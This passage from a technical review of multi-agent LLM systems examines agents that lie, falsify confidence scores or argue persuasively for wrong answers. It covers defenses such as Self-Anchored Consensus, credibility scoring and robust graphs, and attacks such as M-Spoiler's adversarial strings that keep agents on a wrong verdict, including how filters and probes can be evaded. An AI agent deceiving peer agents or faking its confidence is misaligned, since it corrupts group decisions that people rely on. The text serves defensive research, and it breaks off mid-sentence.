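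Having more adversarial agents did not lower accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested two groups on 30 MATH problems, each with four strong agents on a complete graph. One group also had one adversarial and two weak agents, and the other had three adversarial agents. The majority of the honest agents was right 36.7% of the time with one adversarial agent and 60.0% with three. Part of that difference may be chance, but it fits the copying rule, since a single report of 1.0 is already the highest score any agent can send.

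### Why the damage is complete after one round

Lee and colleagues give a single result for rounds one to six of CP-WBFT because nothing changes after the first. On a complete graph, the adversarial agent's confidence score of 1.0 reaches every other agent in round one, and no later message can have a higher score. Agents that copy an answer don't solve the problem again, so once all the honest agents have dropped the right answer, the procedure can't recover it.

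On sparser networks, some agents have no direct link to the adversary. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that their agents copy only once. In a chain of seven, three agents ended up right, which is what one round of copying would produce if the strong agent had a neighbor on each side. Distance protects some agents from copying the lie, but it doesn't necessarily protect the group. On AIME 2025, seven agents in a network with fewer links averaged 21.0% accuracy after the attack instead of zero, but a majority vote on their final answers was still wrong on every problem.

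Strong agents have the most to lose from this. On MATH-500 in the sparser network, CP-WBFT lowered the strong agents' accuracy from 69% to 55% and raised the weak agents' from 43% to 60%. The weak agents could gain by copying strong ones, but this didn't require a rule that also made the strong agents copy.

### Self-Anchored Consensus

Lee and colleagues' alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), ignores the sender's confidence and has each receiver rate the answers itself. DecentLLMs gives this job to a separate group of evaluators, whereas in SAC every agent rates answers for its own use only. The designer sets a number F, the most unreliable neighbors that any agent should have to cope with. The procedure is:

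1. Every agent answers the question alone.
2. Every agent sends its current answer to its neighbors.
3. Each agent rates every answer it has received, and its own, from 0 (clearly incorrect) to 1 (clearly correct). The prompt tells it to solve the problem independently first and warns that some responses may be malicious or unreliable.
4. The agent finds the neighbors whose answers it rated below its own and drops the F lowest-rated ones. If there are fewer than F, it drops only those.
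5. The agent reads its own answer and the remaining ones, sorted by rating, and writes a new answer. The prompt tells it to prefer highly rated answers but to keep its own if it believes that answer is correct.
6. The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for T rounds. Lee and colleagues use T = 6.

The name comes from step 4, where the agent uses its own answer as the anchor for judging the others. Some older filters for numerical agreement have no such anchor. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested one such filter on LLM agents that had to agree on an integer. Each agent discarded a fixed number of the highest and lowest proposals, which worked well against adversaries that pushed toward the extremes. Anand and Pappas note that an adversary could evade the filter by proposing values within the range of honest proposals. In SAC, the corresponding adversary sends a wrong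 answer that the receiver rates at least as highly as its own.

In the running example, agents 1 to 4 give the correct answer, 12, and agents 5 to 7 answer 15. With F = 3, agent 1 solves the problem correctly, rates each answer of 12 at 0.9 and each answer of 15 at 0.1, and drops agents 5, 6 and 7. Agent 7's claimed confidence of 1.0 has no effect.

Agent 5 is worse off. Suppose it repeats its mistake when it checks the answers, so it rates 15 at 0.7 and 12 at 0.5. It then rates all four correct neighbors' answers below its own and drops three of them. It writes its next answer after reading one 12 and two more 15s, and will probably keep 15. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident weak agent can discard correct answers and keep its wrong one.

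Suppose agent 5 doubts its own answer, rating 15 at 0.3 and 12 at 0.7. No correct neighbor falls below agent 5's threshold, so all four correct messages survive, however large F is. To this extent, SAC preserves reliable information for a weak agent. However, agents 6 and 7 give the same answer as agent 5, so they should also get 0.3. Step 4 drops only lower ratings, so the filter removes nothing. Agent 5 can still recover, but only by following the instruction in step 5 to prefer the answers it rated 0.7.

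This protection fails if agent 7 can write a convincing argument for a different wrong answer, such as 17. If agent 5 rates that answer at 0.8, the answer passes the filter and goes to the top of the list. The agents that most need help have the lowest thresholds, so they filter out the least.

### Which networks let good answers through

Because each agent may drop F neighbors, an agent with few links could drop every neighbor that has the right answer. Lee and colleagues therefore require an (F + 1)-robust graph. A graph is r-robust if, for any two groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbors outside that group. With r = F + 1, that agent can drop F outside neighbors and still have at least one left.

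For example, six agents might form two teams of three, with each agent linked to its two teammates and one partner on the other team, so that only one of its three neighbors is outside its team. With F = 1, if everyone on the first team makes the same mistake and rates the second team's correct answer below their own, each of them drops its partner, and the team never uses the correct answer. The graph is not 2-robust, so it fails the condition even for F = 1.

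If all six agents are linked to one another, the smaller of any two groups has at most three members, each with at least three neighbors outside the group. The graph is then 3-robust, which is enough for F = 2. By the same argument, a complete graph of seven agents is 4-robust, which is enough for the F = 3 that Lee and colleagues use in their experiments. Seven agents don't need all 21 links to be 4-robust. If four agents are linked to one another and the other three are each linked to all four, 18 links are enough.

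F = 3 exceeds the classical bound, which allows two Byzantine agents among seven. This is possible because a robust graph guarantees only that enough messages can get through, while the classical protocols guarantee agreement whatever the adversaries send. With a robust graph, agreement also depends on how agents rate their neighbors. Suppose three of an agent's four neighbors outside its group are adversarial. If the agent rates the honest neighbor among the three lowest, it may drop that neighbor and keep an adversarial one, even though the graph is robust.

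### What SAC achieved and what it costs

SAC did far better than CP-WBFT in most of Lee and colleagues' tests, although the two were about equal on BoolQ, one of the five commonsense benchmarks. On complete graphs, they report:

| Questions | All agents, before SAC | All agents, after SAC | Honest majority right, SAC | Honest majority right, CP-WBFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 55.7% | 62.1% | 74.6% | 47.2% |
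| Five commonsense benchmarks | 46.9% | 48.9% | 56.3% | 38.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 61.4% | 58.6% | 76.7% | 0.0% |
| HMMT-25 | 57.1% | 53.3% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The advantage over CP-WBFT is much too large to be due to chance. The exact rate is less certain because the two competition sets are small. The 93.3% on HMMT-25 is 28 of 30 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 98%.

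The comparison with CP-WBFT also makes SAC look better than it is. On HMMT-25, a plain majority vote on the agents' first answers would have scored 100%, so after six rounds of SAC the group missed two problems that it would have solved by voting at the start. Discussion helped more on MATH-500, where the strong agents started at 68% each and the honest majority reached 74.6%. But a vote among four strong agents would probably also beat any one of them, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from SAC.

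Weak agents learned from their neighbors on math but not on commonsense questions. Their accuracy rose from 42% to 55% on MATH-500 with a complete graph, but stayed at 50% on the five commonsense benchmarks. This fits SAC's reliance on the receiver's judgment. A weak agent may recognize a correct calculation it couldn't have produced, but may have no similar way to check a fact it doesn't know.

In some tests, the results also depend on when the agents stop. On RTE, where a model decides whether one statement follows from another, the strong agents on a complete graph started at 79.4%. Over the six rounds, they scored 69.9%, 77.4%, 69.9%, 78.1%, 68.7% and 79.4%. Accuracy was about ten points below the starting level after each odd round but close to it after each even round, so SAC looks harmless if the agents stop on an even round. The GPT-5 agents show a similar pattern on the 30 commonsense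 questions, scoring 68% to 72% after five rounds and 78% to 83% after six, depending on the network. Lee and colleagues' main results come from round six, and stopping at round five to save money would noticeably lower accuracy on the commonsense questions.

Lee and colleagues put the total at n(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents and T rounds. Each agent makes one call for its first answer, then one for rating and one for rewriting in each round. With seven agents and six rounds, that makes 91 calls, compared with seven for a plain vote. The formula counts all of an agent's ratings in a round as one call, but each rating prompt covers only one answer. If every rating needs its own call, an agent on a complete graph makes seven rating calls and one rewriting call per round, and the total rises to 343.

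Larger groups make this worse, because each agent has more answers to rate. Lee and colleagues tested groups of up to nine agents. With six strong agents, two weak and one adversarial, the honest majority answered 87% to 90% of 30 MATH problems correctly under SAC, compared with 23% to 43% under CP-WBFT.

The most serious limit of these experiments is that the attack was aimed at CP-WBFT. SAC doesn't use confidence scores, so falsifying them had no effect on it, and the only attack it faced was an agent sending stored replies meant for other queries. A competent receiver should find most of these easy to reject. Lee and colleagues note that they tested only this one adversarial behavior. They also designed SAC, and they didn't give CP-WBFT an obvious repair such as capping the scores or counting the agents' first answers. Their results are strong evidence against copying whichever neighbor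 claims the most confidence, but not against every use of confidence scores, and they provide little evidence of how SAC would do against an adversary that writes plausible wrong answers.

### Whether hidden-state probes solve the problem

Lee and colleagues falsified the confidence score that an agent reports, so their results apply to CP-WBFT's prompted score. Zheng and colleagues got their perfect results from the hidden-state probe, whose score an agent can't raise by writing "1.0". Whether the probe can withstand an adversary depends on who runs the adversary's model.

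If a company hosts all seven agents and an attacker has changed only agent 7's instructions, the company can still read agent 7's internal states. The probe might then catch the lie, but Zheng and colleagues trained their classifiers on honest mistakes. Their tests include no agent that knows the answer is 12 and deliberately writes 15, so they don't show what score such an agent would get.

If the attacker runs agent 7 on its own machine, the probe offers no protection. The other agents receive only what that machine sends, and the attacker can invent a file of internal states as easily as a confidence score. When Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested defenses against an adversarial agent in *Persuasion from Within*, they rejected the hidden-state version because it assumes access to the internal states of every agent, including the Byzantine ones.

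Ju and colleagues instead calculated each agent's confidence from the probability that its model assigned to the answer it gave. An agent can't simply declare this score, but the system needs the model's output probabilities to calculate it, and an attacker could falsify those on their own machine. They chose this score because it makes the test more favorable to CP-WBFT.

### An adversary that argues well

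Ju and colleagues also test a persuasive adversary, which Lee and colleagues' experiments lacked. Three honest agents running Qwen3.5-9B and one adversarial agent debate multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro for three rounds. The adversary always supports the same wrong option and has been trained to argue for it. Both defenses are adaptations that only control which messages an honest agent reads. Under CP-WBFT, an agent doesn't see messages from neighbors whose measured confidence is lower than its own. Under SAC, with F = 1, it doesn't see the lowest-rated neighbor's reply if that reply scores below its own.

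| Defense | Honest agents right, no attack | Honest agents right, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| CP-WBFT with measured confidence | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| SAC | 68.3% | 36.8% |

Neither defense came close to restoring the original accuracy. Making the confidence score harder to fake recovered about seven percentage points, and receiver-side scoring recovered about 11. The network did not cause SAC's poor result, because a complete graph of four agents is 2-robust, which is all that F = 1 requires. Well-argued wrong answers could get through along with the good ones.

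These figures may understate what SAC can do. In Ju and colleagues' version, a fixed LLM rates the replies, the honest agents run a fairly small model, and one of them has a prompt that makes it suggestible. Stronger agents that solve each problem before rating anything might be harder to mislead. Ju and colleagues were also promoting their own defense, as Lee and colleagues were when they tested CP-WBFT.

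SAC can also reduce coordination when nobody is attacking. In a second test, three honest agents start at random positions from 0 to 20 and have ten rounds to gather at one of them, while the adversary tries to keep them apart. Without an attack, the honest agents succeeded in 45.8% of games with no defense, 25.1% with SAC and 71.5% with CP-WBFT. Under attack, the rate was about 14% in all three cases. Any position is as good as another in this game, so an agent has little basis for rating its neighbors' choices, and filtering them may remove information it needs to coordinate.

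Ju and colleagues' own defense trains the honest agents instead of filtering messages. The team collected honest agents' replies during attacks and trained the model to prefer those that matched the same agent's answer in a debate without an adversary. The trained agents were right 68.8% of the time under attack and 71.3% without an attack. They were also right 68.1% of the time against another team's persuasive adversary, although they had never trained on its messages. These are by far the best results of the three defenses, but neither adversary had a chance to adapt to the trained agents.

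## Experiments with confident language and overconfident models

Even if a group removes confidence scores from its messages, its agents still read one another's prose. If agent 7 can no longer attach a confidence score of 1.0 to its answer of 15, it can still write a paragraph that presents 15 as the only possible answer. Ju and colleagues' persuasive adversary misled its peers without a false score. How much harm such an agent does, and how easy it is to notice, depends partly on how confident the honest agents sound.

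### One persuasive debater

In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) put a single adversarial agent into debates among LLMs. The agent made coherent, confident and misleading arguments, without planted instructions or specially chosen strings of characters. The system's accuracy fell by 10% to 40%, and agreement on wrong answers rose by more than 30%.

Two techniques that normally improve a model's output sometimes strengthened the attack: generating several candidate texts and keeping the best, and retrieving documents to support an argument. Retrieval made flawed arguments look more credible even when it worked poorly. Simple defensive prompts, more agents and more rounds of debate didn't reliably help. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had already reported similar results. Its adversary lowered the accuracy of individual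 agents in the group by up to 30%, and extra agents or rounds had little effect.

These results are good evidence that one agent can persuade a group to accept a wrong answer, but weaker evidence about the effect of confident wording, because a persuasive argument also contains reasons, details and apparent facts. To isolate the effect of the wording, an experimenter would have to send the same argument worded both confidently and hesitantly.

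Agents can also gain influence without trying to mislead. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* had three honest models debate photographs of plants and counted how often one model's reasoning changed another's verdict. Grok-4.20 changed Qwen-VL's verdict 324 times and GPT-4.1's 122 times, while the other two changed Grok's only 27 times in total. Grok revised its verdict in 1.3% of cases, yet it was among the least accurate of the three. Some of its influence may come from how rarely it changed its own verdict, since it kept repeating its case to agents that sometimes changed theirs.

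### A judge that hears a true and a false answer

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested a simpler situation with no discussion. The questions, such as whether sharks can get cancer, came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. One agent explained the correct answer neutrally. Another defended a false answer forcefully, with emotional language and no uncertainty. A judge read both in random order, picked one and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5. They ran the test on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, with the same model playing all three roles each time.

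The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna also weight each question by the judge's confidence, c:

confidence-weighted override rate = (sum of c over the questions the judge got wrong) / (sum of c over all questions)

The weight c is the judge's stated confidence multiplied by the probability that its model assigns to the chosen answer. A stated confidence of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. Suppose a judge is wrong on three questions out of ten. If c is 0.9 for each wrong choice and 0.6 for each right one, the plain error rate is 30%, but the rate weighted by c is 2.7/6.9, or 39%. The two rates are equal if c is the same for every choice, and the weighted rate is higher only when c is higher on average for wrong choices than for right ones.

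Persuasive falsehoods, even those written by small models, led judges to reject true answers, often with high confidence. Most judges were still somewhat less confident when they were wrong, so low confidence gave some warning of an error. Phi-4, one of the largest models tested at 14 billion parameters, was an exception and stated fairly high confidence even in its mistakes.

Agarwal and Khanna's experiment can't show whether a judge picked a false answer because it was persuaded or because it already believed that answer. A small judge model may already believe that sharks don't get cancer, for example, and would then pick that answer however the other agent phrased it. Agarwal and Khanna didn't include a comparison in which both agents write neutrally, which would have shown how much the forceful style added. Their test also favors the lying agent, because the truthful agent isn't allowed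 to argue persuasively.

Agarwal and Khanna varied the word limit for answers from 30 to 300 and found that most models were hardest to mislead at 90 to 120 words. They suggest that very short answers leave out details a judge needs, while long ones leave more room for rhetoric. A limit of around 100 words would be a simple precaution, though the models' results diverged above 120 words, and Phi-4 remained fairly hard to mislead at every length.

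### M-Spoiler and the size of the group

An attacker can also make an honest agent argue for a wrong answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, assume that the attacker knows which model one of the agents runs and can add text to the question. A standard attack searches for a string of characters that makes this model answer wrongly when it works alone. But in a debate, the model may return to the right answer as soon as another agent disagrees.

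M-Spoiler simulates disagreement while searching for an adversarial string. The known model debates a copy of itself instructed to keep contradicting the attacker's answer, and another copy picks the most stubborn of several replies. The search favors strings that keep the known model on the wrong answer throughout the debate, with the most weight on the early turns. The attacker needs no access to the other agents.

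In the main test, agents had to say whether a request was harmful or safe, and the attacker wanted them to call harmful requests safe. Each agent gave its verdict with a reason of at most 15 words. Liu and colleagues put one agent running Qwen2, the model the attacker knew, in groups with different numbers of Llama 3 agents:

| Agents in the group | Standard attack succeeds | M-Spoiler succeeds |
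|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.9% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 54.9% | 64.6% |
| 4 | 39.6% | 54.9% |
| 6 | 30.6% | 35.4% |
| 11 | 14.6% | 22.2% |
| 21 | 9.8% | 13.9% |
| 51 | 8.2% | 11.3% |
| 101 | 6.2% | 9.4% |

A group of two had to agree, and larger groups took a majority vote after the discussion. Qwen2 therefore needed only one other agent to agree with it in a group of two or three, but its success fell by about a third when the group grew from two to three. Each agent read a randomly chosen peer's reply, so in the group of three, a Llama 3 agent read the other Llama 3 agent's reply about half the time.

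The 9.4% for 101 agents is surprisingly high. At least 50 of the 100 Llama 3 agents had to call the request safe, although each had only a 1% chance of drawing Qwen2's reply at any turn. Qwen2 probably didn't persuade that many. The string is part of the question, so it may have fooled many Llama 3 agents directly. If so, M-Spoiler's results combine the effect of persuasion between agents with the effect of a direct attack on each agent.

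Liu and colleagues also report that M-Spoiler's success rate rose from 57.5% with three agents to 72.5% with 15 when the known model was kept at a third of the group. The voting rule can explain this increase, although they conclude that the attack becomes more infectious as the group grows. The attacker needs one of the two other agents in a group of three, but only three of the other ten in a group of 15, where it already has five votes. If each of the other agents has the same independent chance of switching, the 57.5% success rate with three agents implies that this chance is about 35%, which predicts a success rate of 73% with 15. For the standard attack, the same calculation predicts 65%, more than the 57.5% that Liu and colleagues observed.

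Adding agents therefore helps if it shrinks the attacker's share, and may do harm otherwise. This partly conflicts with the persuasion experiments, where extra agents did little against a single adversary. A deliberate adversary can write a new argument for every reply it reads, whereas M-Spoiler's string stays the same.

The other models in the group mattered as much as their number. When Qwen2 was paired with one other model, M-Spoiler succeeded 57.6% of the time with Llama 2, 20.1% with Mistral and 7.6% with Vicuna. It succeeded 13.7% of the time against a group of six different models, compared with 35.4% against Qwen2 and five copies of Llama 3. These results favor mixing models, though some of the benefit may come from including resistant ones like Vicuna. Most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and are now old, but size alone did not prevent the attack, since M-Spoiler succeeded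 89.6% of the time against a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters.

A filter that flags improbable text caught the random-looking strings from the standard search but largely missed the more natural strings from a different search method. Asking each agent to check its own answer before the debate somewhat reduced the attack's success.

### Arguments that people reject

Liu and colleagues also showed ten people 48 of the misled agents' replies. The participants agreed with almost none of the replies to harmful requests and close to 30% of those from a task about whether two questions mean the same thing. An attack on a group of LLMs can therefore succeed even when people find the misled agents' replies unconvincing.

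This is a small study, and one of its two tasks is easier to judge than the other. A request for bomb-making instructions is obviously unsafe, so a participant could reject the verdict without considering the argument. The question pairs are less clear. In one example, the agents decided that asking how to become fluent in English differs from wanting to improve one's English, and a reasonable person might agree. The participants also judged only the replies, while the string in the question may have influenced the agents.

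Even so, the result suggests that people who read transcripts to catch attacks may miss some, because they may pass over a weak argument on the assumption that no agent would believe it. Whether an argument changed other agents' answers is better evidence of danger than whether it sounds convincing to a person.

### How confident honest debaters are

A liar's confidence would be easy to notice if honest agents expressed doubt when they had reason to. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested whether models express such doubt in 60 debates among ten models, including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each debate, two models argued opposite sides of a policy question over three rounds. After each speech, the speaker privately stated its chance of winning.

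Only one side can win a debate, so the two models' stated chances of winning should add up to 100% and average 50%, even if one model is much stronger. Prasad and Nguyen found an average of 72.9% after the opening speeches, which the models wrote without seeing each other's arguments. The average rose to 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with a stated chance above 75%.

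They then ran three further sets of 60 debates in which each model faced a copy of itself:

| Debate | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Two copies that see each other's stated chances | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two copies told that each has a 50% chance | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

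Telling the models the correct figure removed their initial overconfidence, but their confidence still rose during the debate. Seeing the opponent's confidence made almost no difference, although a model has good reason to doubt itself when its opponent also expects to win. Prompting each model to consider why its opponent might win worked better. Average confidence then rose only from 67% to 70% during the debate.

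The timing of the question may explain part of the rise. Each model stated its chance after writing its latest speech but before seeing its opponent's speech from the same round, so the latest arguments it had seen were always its own. A well-calibrated model would allow for the speech it hadn't seen. Prasad and Nguyen couldn't establish who had won, because their LLM judges often disagreed with one another and with themselves. But the models were overconfident whoever won, because two opponents can't both have an 83% chance of winning.

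A model might expect to win a debate even with a weak case, so its confidence in winning may differ from its confidence in being right. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) compares confidence with accuracy more directly, using questions with known answers. Its group of LLMs stated an average confidence of about 83% and was right 73% of the time. The group was overconfident, though by less than the models in the debates.

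### Why an overconfident group hides a liar

Suppose agent 7 always reports a confidence of at least 0.9. An observer knows that one of the seven agents is adversarial, but not which one, and sees a score in that range. If honest agents report such scores for only 10% of their answers, the probability that this one came from the adversary is

(1/7) / (1/7 + 6/7 × 0.1) = 62.5%

If honest agents report them for 80% of their answers, the probability is 17%, barely more than the 14% chance of picking the adversary at random.

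A longer record of scores helps an observer identify the adversary, but it helps more slowly in the overconfident group. If honest scores vary independently from question to question, an observer needs two high scores in a row from one agent to be more than 90% sure that the agent is the adversary in the cautious group, and 18 in a row in the overconfident group. By then, agent 7 may have changed several answers, and it could avoid detection altogether by occasionally reporting a lower score.

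The same applies to confident prose. A calibrated agent should become less certain when a competent peer disagrees for good reasons, so an agent that grew more insistent would stand out in a calibrated group. But in Prasad and Nguyen's debates, agents normally grew more confident when contradicted. Honest agents that behave this way make an adversary harder to spot, even if the system doesn't collect numerical confidence scores.

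### The gap between stated and internal confidence

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* suggests that honest models, too, would fail a lie-detection check in which an operator compares an agent's stated confidence with the model's internal probabilities. Across eight classification tasks and 30 models, Zhang and colleagues compared each model's stated confidence with the probability it assigned to its chosen answer.

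The two kinds of confidence were moderately correlated, at 0.48, when averaged over each combination of task, model and prompt. For individual answers, the average correlation was only 0.135, so one kind accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the other. A large gap between them is therefore common in honest agents and is poor evidence of a lie. Internal probabilities don't reliably show whether an answer is correct either, since a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

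Models trained to follow instructions, which developers usually use to build agents, had worse-calibrated stated confidence than their base models, with an average calibration error of 0.287 compared with 0.191. Their internal probabilities were often close to 1 and their stated scores close to the top of the scale, so neither differed much between sure and doubtful answers. Cues in the prompt, such as approval or criticism, could also raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the internal probability. An adversarial agent might exploit this by praising peers that agree with it, although the study didn't test messages between agents.

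An agent's role can also affect how useful its internal confidence is. In *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), one agent constructs an argument, another audits it, and a separate LLM grades their reasoning. Given a random pair of one seriously flawed and one sound piece of reasoning, the constructor's internal confidence ranks them correctly about 80% of the time, while the auditor's does so only 63% of the time. If an adversary in the auditor's role objected confidently to a correct answer, its internal confidence would therefore be a less reliable sign of the flaw, at least in the essay-scoring tasks behind these figures.

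### What honest confidence can add

Stated confidence can improve a weighted vote even if all the scores are too high, as long as right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues found that, with no adversary present, weighting 16 answers from the same model by their stated confidence beat a plain majority vote.

The advantage didn't carry over to the group in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*. A confidence-weighted vote was right 73.2% of the time and a plain vote 73.4%, also without an adversary. One possible reason is that a reported confidence of 0.8 can mean different things from different models. A single model that overstates its confidence does so for all its answers, but in a mixed group, the most overconfident member gets extra weight.

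In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for confidence by training agents to state and use it. Each agent gives a confidence score from 0 to 10 with its answer. Training rewards correct answers and, through a proper scoring rule, scores that match how often the agent is right. The agents also read their peers' scores while revising, so they can learn when to follow a more confident peer.

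The tests used five copies of a small model and five rounds of debate. Zhu and colleagues also tried starting the debate from the five most varied of ten initial answers, which makes it more likely that somebody begins with the right one. Averaged over their six benchmarks, the results were:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
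| Majority vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied start, training without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Varied start, trained confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Debate with trained confidence scored four to five percentage points higher than ordinary debate, but only one to two and a half points higher than a majority vote. The vote used five answers and the debate used 25, so a vote over 25 answers would have been a fairer comparison. Part of the gain comes from training agents to choose well among answers, with or without confidence scores. When the versions with and without confidence both began with varied answers, confidence added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama.

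These gains are modest but credible, and they extended to two benchmarks the agents hadn't trained on. However, Zhu and colleagues' main experiments include no adversarial agent.

Systems can also use confidence to decide when agents should debate. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) uses a manager agent to classify how parts of an argument relate to one another. Debating every decision corrected 249 predictions but made 236 correct ones wrong. Limiting debate to the 14% of cases in which the manager was least certain worked better. The evidence for where to set the cutoff is weak, since debate improved 54 of the most uncertain predictions and worsened 41, a difference that could be due to chance.

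A gate like this gives a persuasive debater fewer chances to speak, but those chances come when the manager is easiest to sway. It also makes the manager a better target, because a compromised manager that always reports high confidence would never face a debate.

### Whether trained agents become easier to mislead

Agents trained to heed reported confidence do better when the reports are honest, but this doesn't show how they would respond to false ones. Zhu and colleagues' theory also covers only honest reports. They prove that confidence-weighted debate moves the group toward the correct answer on average, provided that all the agents are alike and more confident answers are more often right. An adversarial agent violates the first condition and can violate the second.

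Their model does limit the damage slightly in one example. Six honest agents again each start with six counts for 12 and four for 15, and each answer adds a count equal to its sender's confidence. Honest agents report 0.8 when they answer 12 and 0.6 when they answer 15. If agent 7 is also honest, the expected belief in 12 rises from 60% to about 62% after one round. If agent 7 always answers 15 with a confidence of 1.0, the belief falls to about 58%, compared with 56% in the original model, which counts every answer equally.

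A trained LLM doesn't have to follow this arithmetic. During training, a peer that reports 10 is usually right, so an agent may learn to adopt its answer without checking the reasoning. Agent 7 would then have far more influence than a single count gives it. But training also rewards correct answers, so an agent might instead learn to check its peers' reasoning more carefully. Training made Ju and colleagues' agents much harder to persuade, though that training included attacks.

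A prompt can encourage deference without any training. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, tell debaters to pay special attention to one another's confidence scores because these reflect the reliability of each argument. The prompt asks them to examine an answer further if its score is low, but not if it is high. An agent that follows the prompt closely will focus its scrutiny on answers from agents that honestly report doubt, and may accept a lie that comes with a high score.

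Lee and colleagues' results don't answer the question either, because CP-WBFT's rule forced agents to copy a more confident neighbor. Nobody appears to have published a test in which a liar joins agents that learned to use confidence from honest peers. Such a test would need trained and untrained versions of the same model, and an adversary that sends the same wrong argument with a confidence score of 10 in some debates and 5 in others. If the trained agents accept the argument more often when its score is 10, and the untrained agents accept it equally often at both scores, the training has made the group easier to deceive. If the trained agents reject the argument at both scores, they have learned to judge the argument itself.

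## Experiments with weights earned from past answers and filters on outlying values

A group can judge an agent's reliability by recording how often it has been right, rather than trusting what the agent says about itself. When the answers are numbers, the group can also discard the highest and lowest ones. Both methods did well in their designers' experiments, but mostly against adversaries that didn't try to get around them.

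### Credibility scoring

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a credibility score between 0 and 1 and adjust it after each question. In Trusted MultiLLMN, the leader could set the weights. Here they depend on a separate LLM that acts as a judge:

1. Every agent begins with a score of 0.5 or the score it has carried over from earlier questions.
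2. The agents answer, exchange messages with their neighbors and may revise their answers.
3. A coordinator, an LLM that the designer trusts, reads the answers and the credibility scores and writes the group's answer.
4. The judge gives the group's answer a reward from −1 (misleading) to 1 (good).
5. The judge reads the discussion and divides responsibility for the group's answer among the agents, in shares that add up to 1. The agents never see these shares.
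6. The system updates each agent's score:

new score = old score × (1 + η × (share − 1/n) × reward)

Here n is the number of agents and η sets how fast scores change. An agent with more than an average share of the responsibility gains credibility when the group is right and loses it when the group is wrong. (Ebrahimi and colleagues print the formula without the 1/n. In their worked examples, however, agents with no responsibility for a wrong answer gain credibility, which fits the version above with η at about 0.1.)

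If the agents don't communicate, Shapley values can replace the judge's shares. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in reward from adding its answer to each possible subset of the others' answers. The number of subsets doubles with each extra agent, and agents that communicate would need a new discussion for each subset.

Suppose agent 4 makes the same mistakes as agents 5 and 6, so that on every question agents 1 to 3 are right and agents 4 to 7 are wrong. For simplicity, assume that a weighted vote replaces the coordinator and that η is 1. After each wrong answer, the judge gives a reward of −1 and assigns a quarter of the responsibility to each of agents 4 to 7. This multiplies their scores by 1 − (1/4 − 1/7) = 0.893 and those of agents 1 to 3 by 1 + 1/7 = 1.143.

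| Question | Score of each agent from 1 to 3 | Score of each agent from 4 to 7 | Weight behind right answer | Weight behind wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Second | 0.571 | 0.446 | 1.71 | 1.79 |
| Third | 0.653 | 0.399 | 1.96 | 1.59 |

After two rounds of updates, the three correct agents outvote the other four. With η at 0.1, the group would give twelve wrong answers first.

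### Tests with three adversaries out of five

In the main tests, two honest agents worked with three adversarial ones instructed to introduce subtle errors without being detected. The agents and the coordinator ran on small models, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the system with the same coordinator working without scores. On GSM8K math problems, the scores raised accuracy from 23% to about 42% with LLaMA 3.2 and from 65% to 75.5% with Qwen2.5. The two results come from different networks, since the LLaMA agents formed a chain in order of credibility, while the Qwen agents communicated over six random links, redrawn for each question.

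A plain majority vote did better than credibility scoring on GSM8K, even though three of the five voters were adversarial. Two honest agents can win such a vote if the adversaries give different wrong answers or if some of them switch to the right one. Ebrahimi and colleagues saw adversaries switch, possibly because the honest agents had persuaded them. The system therefore faced weaker opposition than it would have from three agents that stayed adversarial.

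On high-school math and statistics questions, accuracy stayed at about 31% whether one or four of the five agents were adversarial, while simple coordination never exceeded 24%. Guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions, so the group had little accuracy to lose, and the stable result is only weak evidence that it resists adversaries.

The results also depend heavily on the quality of the judge. When LLaMA 3.2 replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, Qwen2.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. On programming tasks, even GPT-4o mini often rewarded broken code, although it had a reference solution and test functions. The group solved 16% of these tasks when its agents were linked in a chain and 12% when they were linked at random, while a single agent solved 32% before any discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that it may make more sense to give the task directly to a stronger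 judge if one is available.

### Estimating a peer's reliability from similar debates

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, have each agent estimate its peers' reliability for itself. Before the system goes into use, three agents debate practice questions with known answers, and each agent stores what everyone said and who was right. In a later debate, the agent retrieves past situations that resemble the current one and calculates

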